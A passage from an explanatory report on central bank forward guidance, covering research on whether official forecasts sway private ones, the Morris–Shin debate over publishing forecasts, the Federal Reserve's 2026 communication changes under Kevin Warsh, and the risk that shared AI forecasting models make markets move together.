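| Recession: policy rate | 0% | 0% |
| Recession: output gap | −1.00% | −0.38% |
| Recession: inflation | −0.50% | 0.06% |
| Recovery: policy rate | 2% | 1% |
| Recovery: output gap | 0% | 0.50% |
| Recovery: inflation | 0% | 0.25% |

A central bank's promise to keep rates low after a slump makes the recession much milder, because people expect a small boom afterwards and spend more in advance. In Woodford's simulation, the slump lasts 15 quarters, and the best policy keeps rates low for five quarters after the slump ends.

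By the time the recovery arrives, however, the promise has already had its effect, and the bank would do better to raise its rate to 2% and avoid the boom. Only its reputation binds it to the promise. If the public expects the bank to raise the rate anyway, nobody believes the promise and the recession is as deep as before.

Campbell and colleagues examined how professional forecasters interpreted the Federal Reserve's guidance between February 1994 and June 2007. After a surprise signal of higher rates, forecasters in the Blue Chip survey lowered their unemployment forecasts for the next three quarters and raised their inflation forecasts, the opposite of what textbook theory implies. The researchers concluded that forecasters took the signal as a sign that the Federal Reserve knew something good about the economy, which made the guidance substantially "Delphic" in their terms.

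Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson came to a similar view in 2018. They measured changes in interest rates in the 30 minutes around each announcement, too short a time for much other news to arrive. After a surprise increase, forecasters expected faster growth. But the surveys of forecasters were monthly, so the revisions could also reflect news from the rest of the month. Michael Bauer and Eric Swanson raised this objection in 2023. For example, a strong jobs report might come out a week before the meeting. Forecasters would raise their growth forecasts, and the Federal Reserve would raise its rate by more than traders expected, because they had underestimated how strongly it reacts to such reports. The surprise and the higher forecasts would coincide even though nobody learned anything about the economy from the announcement. Bauer and Swanson found support for this explanation when they controlled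 for economic news and when they surveyed the Blue Chip forecasters.

Nakamura and Steinsson argue that people learn about the economy from a central bank's announcement, while Bauer and Swanson argue that people learn how the bank reacts to the economy. Announcements could have large effects on interest rates under either account. But if Bauer and Swanson are right, the survey evidence gives much less reason to think that a central bank can change private forecasts by revealing its own view of the economy.

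There is some evidence that promises, or Odyssean guidance, have worked too. In *Forward Guidance and Macroeconomic Outcomes since the Financial Crisis*, Campbell, Fisher and colleagues (2017) used direct measures of the Federal Reserve's private information and attributed the puzzling forecast revisions entirely to Delphic guidance. Much of the movement in interest rates on announcement days remained unexplained, which left room for Odyssean guidance. They estimate that a simple policy rule would have worked better than the bank's guidance just after the financial crisis. From late 2011, when the bank began to name dates, Odyssean guidance appears to have raised output and brought inflation closer to the target. These estimates depend on comparing the actual economy with a hypothetical one.

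### Whether official forecasts change private ones

A central bank and a private forecaster who read the same news will often revise their forecasts in the same direction, even if neither pays attention to the other. Hubert (2011), in *Do Central Bank Forecasts Influence Private Agents?*, tried to separate influence from shared news by using the order of events. He estimated an equation of this form:

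private forecast now = constant + *a* × news + *b* × central bank forecast last quarter + *c* × private forecast last quarter

All three forecasts concern the same future date. The news term is the gap between the latest figure and what forecasters had predicted for it. If *b* differs from zero, the central bank's old forecast helps to predict the new private one, even after allowing for the old private forecast and the news. Hubert also tested whether private forecasts helped to predict the central bank's.

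An earlier version of Hubert (2015) used data from 1999 to 2007 for Sweden, Britain, Japan, Canada and Switzerland. Central bank inflation forecasts predicted later private forecasts in Sweden, Britain and Japan, but there was no evidence that private forecasts predicted later central bank forecasts. There was no robust evidence of influence in Canada or Switzerland. The revised version reports influence in all five countries. Fujiwara (2005), in *Is the central bank's publication of economic forecasts influential?*, had already found the same one-way pattern in Japan.

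The timing shows that the private forecast didn't come first, but it doesn't fully rule out that both forecasts responded to the same news. If the central bank's staff process public data faster than private forecasters, the bank's forecast will predict private revisions even if no private forecaster reads it. A single news term can't capture everything both sides saw.

In *The Impact of Regime Change on the Influence of the Central Bank's Inflation Forecasts*, Hattori, Kong and colleagues (2021) studied 42 Bank of Japan forecasts published between 2004 and 2016. For each one, they compared the last monthly survey of about 40 Japanese forecasters before it with the first survey after it. They controlled for inflation surprises, the expected exchange rate, oil prices and the forecasters' tendency to revise in small steps. When the Bank of Japan's inflation forecast for the next fiscal year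 was one percentage point above the private forecast, private forecasters raised theirs by 0.15 to 0.31 points, depending on the specification.

In a second test, Hattori and colleagues compared changes over a quarter and found that private forecasts moved by 0.70 to 0.76 points for every one-point change in the Bank of Japan's forecast. These larger estimates probably include more shared news, because more news arrives in three months than in one. The monthly estimates are the better guide to influence, and they are well below the one-half assumed in the example at the start of this section. They also come from professional forecasters, who pay far more attention to central banks than most firms do.

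Japan also provides a test of whether a central bank can raise expectations by publishing a higher number. In January 2013, under pressure from the new prime minister, Shinzo Abe, the Bank of Japan adopted a 2% inflation target. Inflation had been below 2% for 15 years. The bank's inflation forecasts for the next year were on average 1.27 percentage points higher than in the earlier period, but private forecasts were only 0.75 points higher. The private forecasters were right to be sceptical, since from 2013 to 2016 the bank's forecasts were too high by an average of 1.2 points and theirs by 0.5. Hattori and colleagues estimate that the increase in official forecasts raised private ones by 0.05 points at most.

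The Bank of Japan's growth forecasts did not become less accurate, and private forecasters did not start to discount them. This suggests that private forecasters doubted the bank's inflation forecasts because the bank had a reason to want high numbers. Hattori and colleagues say the inflation forecasts became more Odyssean, meaning closer to a statement of intent. The bank's interest rate was already near zero, and forecasters doubted that the bank could deliver what it intended.

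### What households take from an announcement

Professional forecasters don't set most prices or wages, and the public rarely reads central bank reports. In *Monetary Policy in the Media Spotlight*, Ayivodji, Briand and colleagues (2026) cite surveys in which well over half of households learn about monetary policy from the news. They also studied more than 50,000 Canadian newspaper articles and found that the tone of coverage affects what households expect for inflation and wages.

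Experiments best separate a central bank's influence on expectations from the effect of news that the bank and the public both see, because researchers randomly assign what each person reads. In a 2022 experiment that Ayivodji and colleagues describe, American households that read a *USA Today* article about a Federal Reserve meeting revised their inflation expectations about half as much as those that read the Fed's own statement. This is good evidence that communication can change expectations, but weaker evidence that it usually does, because people outside an experiment don't have to read the statement.

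Households may also misread a forecast of higher interest rates. In a randomised experiment by Grigoli and colleagues (2026), also cited by Ayivodji and colleagues, American households took a higher policy rate to mean higher inflation and a weaker economy. A central bank that publishes a rising interest-rate path to lower inflation expectations could therefore raise them among households while lowering them among traders. Supporters of publication could reply that the bank should explain what the higher rate is for, but that would help only if the press conveyed the explanation accurately.

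### Sweden's rate path and Australia's yield target

The main objection to guidance is that it fails, or constrains the bank, when events change. In Sweden it failed because traders did not believe it. In *Forward Guidance as a Monetary Policy Tool in Theory and Practice*, Svensson (2013) examines September 2011, when the Riksbank published a high and rising path for its policy rate while traders expected a low and falling one. The market path turned out to be a good forecast. The policy rate, then 2%, had fallen to zero by October 2014. Because traders did not believe the published path, it had less effect on longer-term interest rates than it otherwise would have.

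Svensson attributes the gap mainly to the Riksbank's policy of "leaning against the wind", which meant keeping interest rates higher than its inflation target required, to restrain household borrowing. He was a deputy governor of the Riksbank at the time and voted for lower rates, so he is not a neutral observer. But even if his explanation is wrong, the case counts against Woodford's argument that a central bank should know more than outsiders about its own future decisions, because outsiders predicted the Riksbank's decisions better than the bank did.

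Sweden is not typical, though. Coroneo shows that traders in Britain have recently kept expecting lower rates than the Bank of England went on to set. She also cites research that attributes the Federal Reserve's past advantage in forecasting inflation to its knowledge of its own intentions. In New Zealand, financial conditions were sometimes tighter and sometimes looser than the central bank intended, and Svensson describes one case in which the bank lowered its next published path to roughly what traders already expected. A defender of publishing these paths can say that it made the disagreements visible, so the bank could correct either the traders or itself.

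Australia had the opposite problem. Traders believed its guidance at first, but the guidance then became too costly to keep. In March 2020, the Reserve Bank of Australia set a target of 0.25% for the yield on three-year government bonds and committed to buying bonds to hold the yield at its target, which it lowered to 0.1% in November. A three-year yield is roughly the average policy rate that traders expect over three years, so the target amounted to a promise of rates near zero. The bank also said it did not expect to raise its policy rate until 2024 at the earliest.

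In October 2021, inflation came in higher than expected, so traders concluded that rates would rise sooner and sold the bonds. To hold the yield at its 0.1% target, the bank would have had to buy more and more of them at prices it no longer thought justified. It stopped defending the target, formally abandoned it on 2 November, and raised its policy rate in May 2022. In its own review that year, the bank described the exit as disorderly and acknowledged some damage to its reputation.

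Some Federal Reserve policymakers had raised this kind of objection in 2004, when they worried that a promise to raise rates at a "measured" pace would restrict them later. Woodford replied in 2005 that a promise is useful partly because it restricts the bank, but that promises about dates restrict it in the wrong way. He argued that a bank should instead name the conditions under which it will change its rate. In 2011 Charles Evans, then president of the Chicago Fed, proposed a rule of this kind, under which the Fed would keep its rate at zero until unemployment fell below 7% or expected medium-term inflation rose above 3%.

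The Australian case supports this reply. The bank had also said it would not raise rates until inflation was sustainably within its 2–3% target range. That condition would have let it raise rates early if inflation returned early. The yield target could not adjust in the same way, because it applied to a bond with a fixed maturity date. There is also some evidence that traders understand conditions. When the Federal Reserve linked low rates to the labour market in its 2003 and 2004 statements, Treasury yields became more sensitive to the monthly jobs figures.

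Conditions don't solve the whole problem. Woodford accepts that no rule can list every event that might matter, and nobody had listed the pandemic and its aftermath. Even a path that a bank presents only as a forecast may bind it a little, since Coroneo cites evidence that previously announced paths influence later rate decisions. Kevin Warsh avoided that risk in 2026 by withholding his projection from the dot plot, but this gave the public less information.

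### Publishing a model's forecast

Hubert, Fujiwara, and Hattori and colleagues all studied forecasts that officials had made or approved, so we can only infer what would change if the published number came from an AI model whose reasoning the bank could not fully explain.

An AI model's forecast could still serve as Delphic guidance, because people can rely on a forecaster with a good record without understanding its method. But in Hubert's 2015 results, the influence of central bank forecasts did not come from greater accuracy. If that influence came from what the forecasts revealed about policy, an accurate model would have little influence unless the committee adopted its forecast, because traders would want to know whether the people who set the rate believed it.

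Odyssean guidance would be harder. Only the committee can make a promise, and to state useful conditions it has to know which events would change the forecast. Shapley values, which the Czech National Bank uses, can show how much import prices contributed to a particular forecast, but not what the forecast would be if import prices fell. The bank could run the model again with lower import prices and publish the result, but this works only if the model has learned cause and effect. BISTRO forecasts higher inflation when the user assumes a higher policy rate, so publishing its results would wrongly suggest to the public that raising rates increases inflation.

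Revisions would also be hard to interpret. Suppose a bank retrains its model and the published inflation forecast rises from 2% to 2.6%. Outsiders could not tell whether the rise came from a worse outlook or from the change in the model, and traders might push up interest rates in either case. The bank could reduce the confusion by also publishing the old model's forecast from the new data.

Japanese forecasters discounted the Bank of Japan's inflation forecasts because the bank wanted them to come true. They might have trusted forecasts from an AI model that officials could not adjust. But a model trained on years of very low Japanese inflation would probably have forecast more of the same, and publishing that forecast would have reinforced the low expectations the bank was trying to raise.

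## The case for publishing fewer forecasts

Some economists agree that official forecasts influence people and conclude that central banks should publish fewer of them. They worry that people who hear a central bank's forecast may neglect what they know themselves, and that a bank may hesitate to depart from a published forecast when the economy changes. Both concerns motivated the changes that the Federal Reserve made in 2026.

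### Why people rely too much on a public forecast

Morris and Shin (2002) make the standard argument about neglected private knowledge in *Social Value of Public Information*. They build on John Maynard Keynes's comparison of investors to readers entering a newspaper beauty contest, who win by picking the faces that other readers pick. In their model, each person tries to choose a number close to both the true state of the economy and the numbers other people choose. Similarly, a firm setting its prices for the next year wants to allow for the inflation that will actually occur without charging much more or less than its competitors. The weight on matching others is *r*, and the weight on being right is 1 − *r*.

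Everyone sees the same public forecast, and each person also has a private estimate. The precision of a forecast is one divided by its average squared error, so halving the typical error makes a forecast four times as precise. The public forecast has precision α and each private estimate has precision β. People who only wanted to be right would give the public forecast a weight of α / (α + β), which is one-half if the two are equally precise.

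People who also want to match others have to guess what others will do. They can't see anyone else's private estimate, but they know that everyone has seen the public forecast, which makes it especially useful for guessing. Suppose that *r* is 0.75, both precisions are 1, and everyone starts by giving their own estimate a weight of 0.5. The best response to this is to lower that weight to 0.31. Once everyone has done so, the best response is 0.24, then 0.22, and the process settles at 0.20. The public forecast ends up with a weight of 0.80. The general formula is

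weight on the public forecast = α / (α + β(1 − *r*))

If the central bank forecasts 4% inflation and a firm's own estimate is 2%, the firm will set its prices as if it expected 3.6%, although its best guess from the two figures is 3%. This is rational, because the firm would do worse if it alone set different prices.

### When a public forecast does harm

Morris and Shin measure the harm by the average squared distance between people's numbers and the truth. They leave out the benefit of matching others because, in their game, one person's gain is another's loss. The result is

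loss = (α + β(1 − *r*)²) / (α + β(1 − *r*))²

The table keeps *r* at 0.75 and β at 1 and varies the precision of the public forecast.

| Precision of the public forecast (α) | Weight its accuracy justifies | Weight people give it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no public forecast) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.125 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.22 |

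A very imprecise public forecast increases the loss by a third, because people give it three times the weight it deserves. Above a precision of 0.125, every improvement reduces the loss, but publishing nothing is still better until precision reaches 0.5. A forecast as precise as the private estimates clearly helps. Morris and Shin advise official bodies that face a well-informed private sector to publish more only if they can be very precise.

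The harm may be greater if the average matters most, as it does for a central bank with an inflation target. Individual errors tend to cancel out across many people, but an error in the public forecast affects everyone in the same direction. If private errors were fully independent, the average would be exactly right without a public forecast, but would have a mean squared error of 0.64 with a public forecast of precision 1. Morris and Shin call this example simplistic because people share many of their sources, so their errors don't fully cancel out.

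They also give the example of Australia, which switched from monthly to quarterly trade figures because officials thought noise in the monthly ones was making financial markets too volatile.

### Svensson's reply

Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information*, a comment on the original paper, uses the same formulas to argue for transparency. A more precise public forecast does harm only if

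α / β < (2*r* − 1)(1 − *r*)

The right-hand side has a maximum of 1/8, when *r* is 0.75, so the table above uses the value most favourable to Morris and Shin. If *r* is 0.5 or less, meaning that people care at least as much about being right as about matching others, more precision always helps. Even when *r* is 0.75, more precision can do harm only if the central bank's typical error is more than 2.8 times that of an individual firm or household.

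Svensson considers this very unlikely, because central banks spend far more on collecting and analysing data than any private agent does. He cites Christina and David Romer, who found the Federal Reserve's forecasts more accurate than private ones. If public and private forecasts are equally precise, the public forecast always does more good than harm. British evidence supports him. Coroneo found that the Bank of England's inflation forecasts were about as accurate as those of professional forecasters, despite the large errors of recent years. Professional forecasters can also read the Bank's forecasts, and would probably do somewhat worse without them.

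In *Social Value of Public Information*, published in the same issue of the journal, Morris, Shin and Tong accepted Svensson's conclusions and called the remaining questions empirical. They pointed out that the precision a public forecast needs to be better than none, β(2*r* − 1), can be high. When *r* is 0.95, the public forecast has to be nine-tenths as precise as a private estimate.

They also questioned the assumption that everyone's errors are independent. If most forecasters believe the same flawed story about the economy, their private estimates will share an error. They give an example in which *r* is 0.5, a value at which more precision could do no harm in the original model. The bank can publish either its best estimate, which contains some of the shared error, or a cruder one that doesn't. In one version, the cruder estimate has twice the average squared error (1 rather than 0.5),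 yet publishing it leads to a smaller loss (0.35 rather than 0.39). The cruder estimate works better because it is independent of the error people already share.

This result depends on how strongly the shared error affects the bank's information. Svensson prefers a lower value for that effect, at which publishing the best estimate reduces the loss to 0.20. He also cites economists who found that more public information helps when they changed other parts of the model, for example by giving firms some power over their prices. The assumption that matching others has no value for society is also open to question. If customers benefit when firms set similar prices, a forecast that brings prices together does some good even when it is slightly wrong.

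### What this implies for AI forecasts

Even under Morris and Shin's assumptions, a more accurate AI forecast generally strengthens the case for publication. If the central bank's forecast starts out as precise as private estimates and an AI model cuts its typical error by 15%, its precision rises from 1 to 1.38 and the loss falls from 0.68 to 0.54.

But private forecasters can use AI too. Suppose that new tools halve their typical errors, raising β from 1 to 4, while the bank's forecast stays at a precision of 1. The loss falls to 0.31, but it would be only 0.25 without the bank's forecast. The forecast, which used to help, now does harm even though it is as accurate as before. A central bank therefore can't decide whether to publish by looking only at its own forecasting record.

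A central bank's AI model may make some of the same mistakes as private models, because many forecasting models learn from the same official statistics. The bank would have to check both how wrong its model is on average and whether it is wrong at the same times as private forecasters.

Existing estimates of influence don't show whether people give official forecasts too much weight. Hattori and colleagues, for example, estimated that private forecasters gave the Bank of Japan's inflation forecast a weight of up to 0.31. If the forecasters cared only about accuracy, this would mean that the bank's forecast was 0.45 times as precise as their own information and that publishing it helped. If *r*, the strength of their desire to match others, was 0.75, the same weight would mean that the bank's forecast was only 0.11 times as precise and that publishing it did harm. To tell these cases apart,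 researchers need to know how much forecasters want to match others, which is hard to observe.

### Evidence that the Federal Reserve crowds out other research

In Morris and Shin's formulas, people have a fixed amount of private information. In reality, people have to collect it, and Morris and Shin warn that people will have less reason to do so if they rely on the public forecast. *Fed Communication and Market Attention* (Milo, 2026) tests this idea on more than 300,000 reports that 26 teams of professional forecasters wrote over 26 years. Milo used language models to measure how much of each report was about the Federal Reserve and to extract more than 400,000 numerical forecasts.

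Clear communication from the Federal Reserve could save forecasters the trouble of working out what it will do, leaving them more time to study the economy. Or it could give them so much to analyse that they spend more time on the Federal Reserve. Milo found evidence of the second effect. On average, a quarter of the text Milo studied concerned the Federal Reserve. The share rose from 20% to 40% before its policy announcements, while the amount of independent economic research fell. The topics in its meeting minutes also influenced what forecasters studied.

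Milo then compared forecasters who made predictions on the same date. Those who devoted a larger share of their research to the Federal Reserve, by about 15 percentage points, had typical errors that were 0.02 percentage points smaller for the policy rate, but 0.05 points larger for GDP growth and 0.14 points larger for quarterly inflation at an annual rate. One would expect this pattern if research on the Federal Reserve displaced research on the economy. But the differences are small. Forecasters also choose what to study, so those who specialise in interest rates may be worse at forecasting inflation for other reasons. And if the Federal Reserve published less, it would still hold meetings, and forecasters might work even harder to guess the result.

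### Can central banks talk too much?

A central bank uses market prices to learn what traders think about the economy, and it may also lose some of this information when people pay too much attention to the bank. In *Can central banks talk too much?*, a speech he gave as head of research at the BIS, Shin (2017) warned that prices become less informative if traders focus on the bank's statements and actions. The prices then partly reflect what traders think of the bank.

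Shin's example was the inflation swap, a contract in which one side pays a fixed rate and the other pays whatever inflation turns out to be. The fixed rate should show what traders expect inflation to be. But he observed that swap rates had begun to move in lockstep with ordinary bond yields. Morris and Shin (2018) suggest one reason in *Central Bank Forward Guidance and the Signal Value of Market Prices*. If a central bank makes known that it watches the swap rate, traders who see the rate fall will expect looser policy and buy bonds, which pushes yields down too.

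They also offer an explanation that doesn't involve communication. When bond yields are very low, investors looking for a steady income may enter swaps to receive the fixed payments, which would also link the two rates. The swap market is therefore suggestive evidence at best. Shin wanted central banks to interpret market prices with more awareness of their own influence on them, but he did not call for silence.

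### The Federal Reserve under Kevin Warsh

In June 2026, the Federal Reserve under Chair Kevin Warsh left forward guidance out of its policy statement. The statement was less than half as long as the last one under his predecessor, according to *Fed Scraps Forward Guidance Under Chair Kevin Warsh* (Daly, 2026). Warsh said the committee had agreed that guidance was "not well suited to the current policy conjuncture". Although he left his own projection out of the dot plot, he encouraged his colleagues to keep submitting theirs.

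Warsh's reasons match both concerns about publication. Saphir reports that Warsh has long argued that forward guidance locks policymakers into a path for interest rates without enough regard for new data. Australia's experience with its yield target supports this argument. In July, Warsh added that markets would pay more attention to economic data if the Federal Reserve communicated less, an argument Milo cites as a motive for studying forecasters' reports. The journalist Hoffman (2026), in *The Fed’s forecasts keep missing, so it may stop making them*, offers a simpler reason, that the Federal Reserve has forecast badly for some time. In Morris and Shin's model, however, a poor record justifies silence only if private forecasters do much better.

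In the June dot plot, nine policymakers expected to raise rates during 2026, eight expected no change and one expected a cut. Warsh joked that they had submitted their projections in pencil, with big erasers. If policymakers do feel free to revise their dots, the argument that publishing them locks the committee in is weaker. Publishing them is more dangerous if the public takes them for promises.

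Mervyn King, governor of the Bank of England from 2003 to 2013, is one of the leaders of the task force carrying out the communications review that Warsh launched in June. The Federal Reserve named him in July, along with members of four other task forces (ABC News, *Andreessen, Chetty among leaders of Fed's new task forces evaluating operations*, 2026). King helped make the Bank of England more open, but he was deliberately vague about forecasts because he did not want to pretend to know the future. A Chinese news report, 杨's *美联储主席沃什重磅出手*, describes King's views and quotes Warsh as saying that the dot plot would remain, at least in the short term.

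The Federal Reserve (2026) released another set of economic projections after its September meeting. Warsh had said in June that a new communications framework might be in place by the end of the year. In a speech on 19 November, *Monetary Policy Communication*, Philadelphia Fed president Paulson (2026) was still looking forward to the task force's insights. The task force does not appear to have published recommendations by early December.

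### How markets and commentators reacted

After the June meeting, Yelena Shulyatyeva of the Conference Board, a business research group, told Daly that the change would make markets more volatile. Derek Tang of the research firm MPA Macro said investors might demand higher returns to make up for the uncertainty. Long-term interest rates could still fall if the Federal Reserve became more credible on inflation. These predictions would be hard to test on market data from 2026, when a war and large swings in oil prices were also moving markets.

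Traders looked for guidance wherever they could find it. In June, they priced in a strong likelihood of a rate rise by September, according to Saphir. In August, Warsh told the Federal Reserve's annual conference at Jackson Hole that "we have work to do" on inflation. Clark Center Forum's *Clearer communications* (2026) explains that investors took this to mean rates would probably rise. By late October, the policy rate was a quarter of a percentage point higher than in June. A central bank that publishes less can still influence expectations, but its influence depends more on how people interpret a few words.

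In *Interrogating confusion at the Fed*, the economist Sahm (2026) finds the new approach confusing. She advises readers to ignore Warsh's press conferences, which she considers low on substance, and to follow John Williams, president of the New York Fed, for the committee's view. If many investors did this, attention would move from the committee's published projections to one person's speeches, which Warsh does not want.

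### Explaining the reaction function

Several of Warsh's colleagues want the Federal Reserve to explain how it makes decisions, even if it says less about where interest rates are going. Beth Hammack, the president of the Cleveland Fed, set out her own reaction function in October (Hammack 2026, *Trimming the Sails*). She argued that this differs from forward guidance and that explaining the Fed's moves makes it accountable, according to Central Banking's *Hammack* (2026).

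Saphir notes that the dot plot doesn't show how each policymaker's forecasts for inflation and the labour market affect their view of interest rates. A dot at 4% could come from someone who expects high inflation or from someone who would raise rates even if inflation were moderate. If inflation falls, the first will probably change their mind and the second may not, but outsiders can't tell which of them a dot belongs to.

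Other officials take similar positions. Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed's Waller says forward guidance 'more art than science'* that Christopher Waller, a Federal Reserve governor, accepts less communication but doesn't want to abandon it. Alberto Musalem, the president of the St Louis Fed, argued for a clearly communicated policy framework in a speech in London (Musalem (2026), in *How and Why*). Koroes (2026), in *Fed should avoid communicating without a framework*, summarises the position as the title states it. Paulson said that "volume is not the same as clarity". She argued that if people understand how the Federal Reserve will respond to the economy, it doesn't need to say as much when new data arrive.

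Morris and Shin's model supports publishing fewer forecasts more strongly than it supports silence. They distinguish between a central bank's intentions, which it knows very well, and matters such as the right level of share prices, on which it may know no more than anyone else. Information about intentions, such as a reaction function, is precise, so people can safely give it a lot of weight. A reaction function also leaves them with a reason to study the economy, because they have to work out for themselves which conditions will arise.

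However, a committee may not have a single reaction function. In October 2026, the Federal Reserve voted 10–2 to keep its rate unchanged, and Hammack was one of the two who wanted an increase. A trader who had predicted the decision from her reaction function alone could easily have been wrong. Explanations of reaction functions are useful only if they cover the members whose votes decide the outcome, or if the committee agrees on a joint explanation.

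Accountability matters even more if a bank uses forecasts it doesn't publish. Withholding an AI forecast stops firms and traders from reacting to it directly, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether a forecast that policymakers still act on was any good.

### Scenarios as a middle course

A scenario describes what might happen to the economy and how the central bank would respond. With several scenarios, a bank can explain its reaction function without committing itself to one forecast. The bank in the earlier example, which offsets 0.8 of the gap between inflation and its 2% target, could publish this table:

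| Scenario | Inflation if the bank did nothing | Reduction the bank would aim for | Resulting inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy prices fall | 3% | 0.8 points | 2.2% |
| Energy prices stay the same | 4% | 1.6 points | 2.4% |
| Energy prices rise | 5% | 2.4 points | 2.6% |

A reader can work out from these three cases that the bank would aim for a reduction of 3.2 points if inflation were heading for 6%, a case that isn't in the table. The table doesn't show which scenario is most likely, so firms and traders still have to use their own judgment about energy prices.

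Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, recommended using scenarios more in his 2024 review of forecasting at the Bank of England. As Coroneo explains, he advised the Bank to replace its fan charts, which he found conceptually weak and of little interest to the public. He also advised it to put less emphasis on its central forecast, which relies on the interest-rate path traders expect. Scenarios could instead include a realistic policy response, which staff would derive from the committee's past behaviour or from policy rules. Bernanke did not recommend publishing policymakers' rate forecasts in a dot plot. He considered that a highly consequential step and left the decision for later.

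In November 2026, the Bank of England still published its fan charts and central projection. The fans now reflect past forecast errors, whereas Coroneo described the earlier ones as relying heavily on judgment. Readers can also use the Bank's illustrative policy rules to learn a little more about how it might respond to events.

Coroneo warns that a bank publishing scenarios has to choose which risks to include, that too many scenarios would obscure the message, and that readers may fix on one and ignore the central forecast. A set of scenarios also doesn't show how likely each one is. She therefore wants central banks to publish density forecasts as well. But a density forecast would again give people an official view of the most likely outcome, which is what Morris and Shin worry about.

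In *Current Issues in Forward Guidance*, a note for the International Monetary Fund, Adrian (2026) also favours scenarios over commitments to a future interest rate. He argues that central banks shouldn't try to eliminate market volatility. Price movements caused by new economic data are more informative and less disruptive than those caused by traders changing their minds about the bank's intentions. On this view, a good communications policy would make markets react more to data and less to officials' speeches.

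AI models could produce many scenarios with little effort, but only some would be reliable. BISTRO gets the effect of the policy rate wrong, so a central bank that used it for scenarios would need a different model to estimate the effect of its own response.

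## The case that shared AI models make markets less stable

The less a central bank publishes, the more traders have to rely on their own forecasts, which they increasingly make with AI. The fourth view is that this reliance becomes dangerous if most traders use the same few models. Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, has written about the risk since 2017. Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calls this shared use a monoculture, after farmland planted with a single crop, which one disease can destroy. In 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the G20 countries, also warned that similar models and data could make markets move together. In 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI could lead firms to take similar positions and react alike under stress.

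### How similar models could make a forecast come true

The feared process has five steps:

1. Firms use the same models and data. Only a handful of companies can afford to build the most capable models, and most financial firms buy data from the same vendors, such as Bloomberg, LSEG and S&P. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, add less variety than one might expect, because their developers train them on much the same data.
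2. The models produce similar forecasts, so the firms take similar positions. If the models all project lower interest rates, for example, the firms all buy long-term bonds.
3. Unexpected news arrives, such as a high inflation figure, and the models revise their forecasts in the same direction at the same time.
4. The firms sell together. Few buyers are left, so the price falls further than the news justifies.
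5. Other firms' models treat the fall as new information, and those firms sell too. When developers later retrain the models, the fall is in the training data and seems to confirm the forecast.

To see how a worthless forecast can come true in this way, suppose ten equally large funds trade a bond. Each fund that sells lowers the price by 0.3%, and each that buys raises it by 0.3%. A central bank's statement contains an unusual phrase that has no bearing on the bond's value, but one AI model forecasts a 3% fall.

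| Funds that sell | Funds that buy | Change in price |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0% |
| 6 | 4 | −0.6% |
| 10 | 0 | −3.0% |

If all ten funds use the model, its forecast is exactly right. A developer who retrained it on that day's prices would find that the phrase came before a 3% fall and leave the model as it was. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data produced by its own use doesn't change it. They compare this state to an echo chamber. A different model might have smaller errors once people used it, but the developer can't learn that from data produced under the current one.

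The example leaves out investors who would buy the bond once it was 3% too cheap. If they brought the price back within an hour, a model forecasting the next few minutes would still look right, but one forecasting the next month would not. The danger is therefore greatest for very short forecasts, for assets whose value is hard to judge, and in a crisis, when the investors who would normally buy have no money.

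A central bank can become part of the monoculture too. Danielsson argues that most authorities can't build frontier models themselves, so they use either the same suppliers as the firms or less capable open-weight models. He names the Bank of Korea, which runs its own platform on a Korean model, as the exception. If a shared model misses a risk, the supervisor and the firms both miss it, and the supervisor may take their agreement as evidence that all is well. A rate-setting committee could make the same mistake by treating market forecasts as independent support for its own AI forecast. The forests at the ECB and the Czech National Bank are less exposed because the banks built them for their own purposes, but they are still trained on official statistics that everyone uses.

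### Calmer days and faster crises

*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) uses game theory to examine how AI affects a market under stress. When a shock hits, each bank or fund can either stay or run, which means selling and withdrawing its money. Running from a shock that soon passes means selling at low prices unnecessarily, while staying in a real crisis can mean bankruptcy. The best choice depends on what everyone else does, so both calm and panic can be self-fulfilling. AI processes information better and faster, and firms that use it often share data. In the model, these features make existing weaknesses, such as heavy borrowing, more dangerous and crises faster and more severe.

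Danielsson's later work explains why the same technology can make ordinary days calmer. A financial firm tries to maximise profit on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000, and on those days AI may help it absorb small shocks or even buy when others sell. On the remaining day it cares only about survival, and the first firm to sell gets the best price. When the investment firm Archegos collapsed in 2021, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank sold quickly and lost little, while Credit Suisse and Nomura were slowest and lost $5.5 billion and $2.87 billion respectively.

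Danielsson expects AI to shorten such a race from days or weeks to minutes or hours. Central banks usually stop a run by lending to firms that need cash, but officials need time to meet and decide. An AI system is more likely to sell at once if it predicts that help will arrive too late. The likelihood of a crisis therefore depends partly on how fast officials can act.

This argument is hard to test because it implies small swings most of the time and rare large ones, so several calm years would not count against it. Danielsson adds that firms will trust AI because of its record in normal times, although its training data contain few crises. He may be right, but nobody has yet measured how similar large firms' models are.

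### How machines read central bank statements

Similar models are especially likely to cause simultaneous trades in the seconds after a central bank's announcement, when every trader receives the same text. A typical program divides the statement into sentences and labels each one hawkish (pointing to higher interest rates), dovish (pointing to lower ones) or neutral. It then calculates a score:

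score = (hawkish sentences − dovish sentences) / all sentences

A statement of 40 sentences, of which 12 are hawkish and 6 dovish, scores 0.15. If the previous statement scored 0.05, the program may sell bonds.

Some programs label the tone of sentences by counting words from a list. Others use a language model adapted to financial text, such as FinBERT, or prompt a generative model like ChatGPT. Ayivodji and colleagues used all three methods on Canadian newspaper coverage of monetary policy. The resulting tone measures improved forecasts of GDP growth and inflation. The Bank of Canada's policy rate also tended to be higher when the tone was more positive, even after the researchers accounted for policy's influence on the news. They excluded the generative model's scores from that conclusion because its training data overlapped with the period they studied.

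*Trillion Dollar Words*, by Shah, Paturi and Chava (2023), is the best-known test of how well models classify a central bank's own words. It compared models' labels for sentences from the Federal Reserve's minutes, speeches and press conferences with labels assigned by people. The best model, a fine-tuned version of RoBERTa, had an F1 score of about 0.7. F1 combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1. Newer models are probably better, but people disagree about what some sentences mean, which limits how high any score can go.

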